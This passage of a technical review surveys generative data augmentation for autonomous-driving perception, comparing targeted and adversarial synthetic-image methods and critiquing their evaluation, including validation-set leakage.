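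Prompted edits can fill a known gap in the data. *FrozenDrive* (2026) reports large gains at night from training images redrawn as night scenes. Its starting model had trained only on scenes in normal conditions, so it had plenty of room to improve. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) reports results for a driving policy rather than a detector. Synthetic clips making up 2% or less of the training set reportedly improved performance on the cases they targeted without harming driving in general.

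In *Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest* (Röhrich, Gleißner and colleagues, 2026), a diffusion model repaints all of a street photograph except the parts where a segmentation network's predictions are least certain. The network then trains only on the original pixels, so a mistake by the generator can't create a wrong label. After three rounds using a tenth of each training set, mean IoU rose from 59.6 to 61.2 on BDD100K and from 69.6 to 72.2 on Cityscapes.

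Röhrich and colleagues also tested how much the choice of region matters, which the older studies didn't do directly. After one round on Cityscapes, repainting around randomly chosen classes raised mean IoU by 1.0 point, and repainting around the most uncertain classes raised it by 2.1. Training on the uncertain regions without any repainting raised it by only 0.5. About half of the 2.1-point gain therefore came from targeting uncertain classes. But they target regions where the network is already unsure, and don't search for edits that make it fail.

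One exception, from road maintenance, is adversarial. *Joint Training of Image Generator and Detector for Road Defect Detection* (2025) trains a generator to draw road damage that a detector misses, then retrains the detector on real and generated images. The generator's training objective includes the negative of the detector's loss, so the objective improves as the detector does worse. This is close to the older methods, but the generator draws defects in the road surface instead of vehicles or traffic lights.

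Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent gains, in *DriveDreamer-RSI*. In each of three rounds, they find the nuScenes scenes where a StreamPETR detector does worst and the classes it misses there. An agent based on GPT-6 then edits similar training scenes by adding objects of those classes or changing the weather, and a video generator turns the edited frames into labelled clips. The method targets weaknesses but isn't adversarial, because they don't check whether the detector fails on the edited scenes. Real data alone gave an mAP of 39.8. Regenerating the training scenes without targeting gave 41.9, and three rounds of targeted edits gave 46.0 with about half as many generated frames.

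This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of targeting, because the targeted scenes contain new objects and the regenerated ones don't. Yao and colleagues also tried choosing scenes at random in the third round, but they report only that the agent added objects less often, not the detector's resulting mAP. They also choose the weak scenes from the same validation set they use for the final score. Each round uses 75 of the 150 validation scenes as references. The agent never edits those scenes, but it sees them and learns which classes the detector misses, so the training data increasingly suits the validation set. A score on the separate nuScenes test set would show how much of the gain carries over to other roads.
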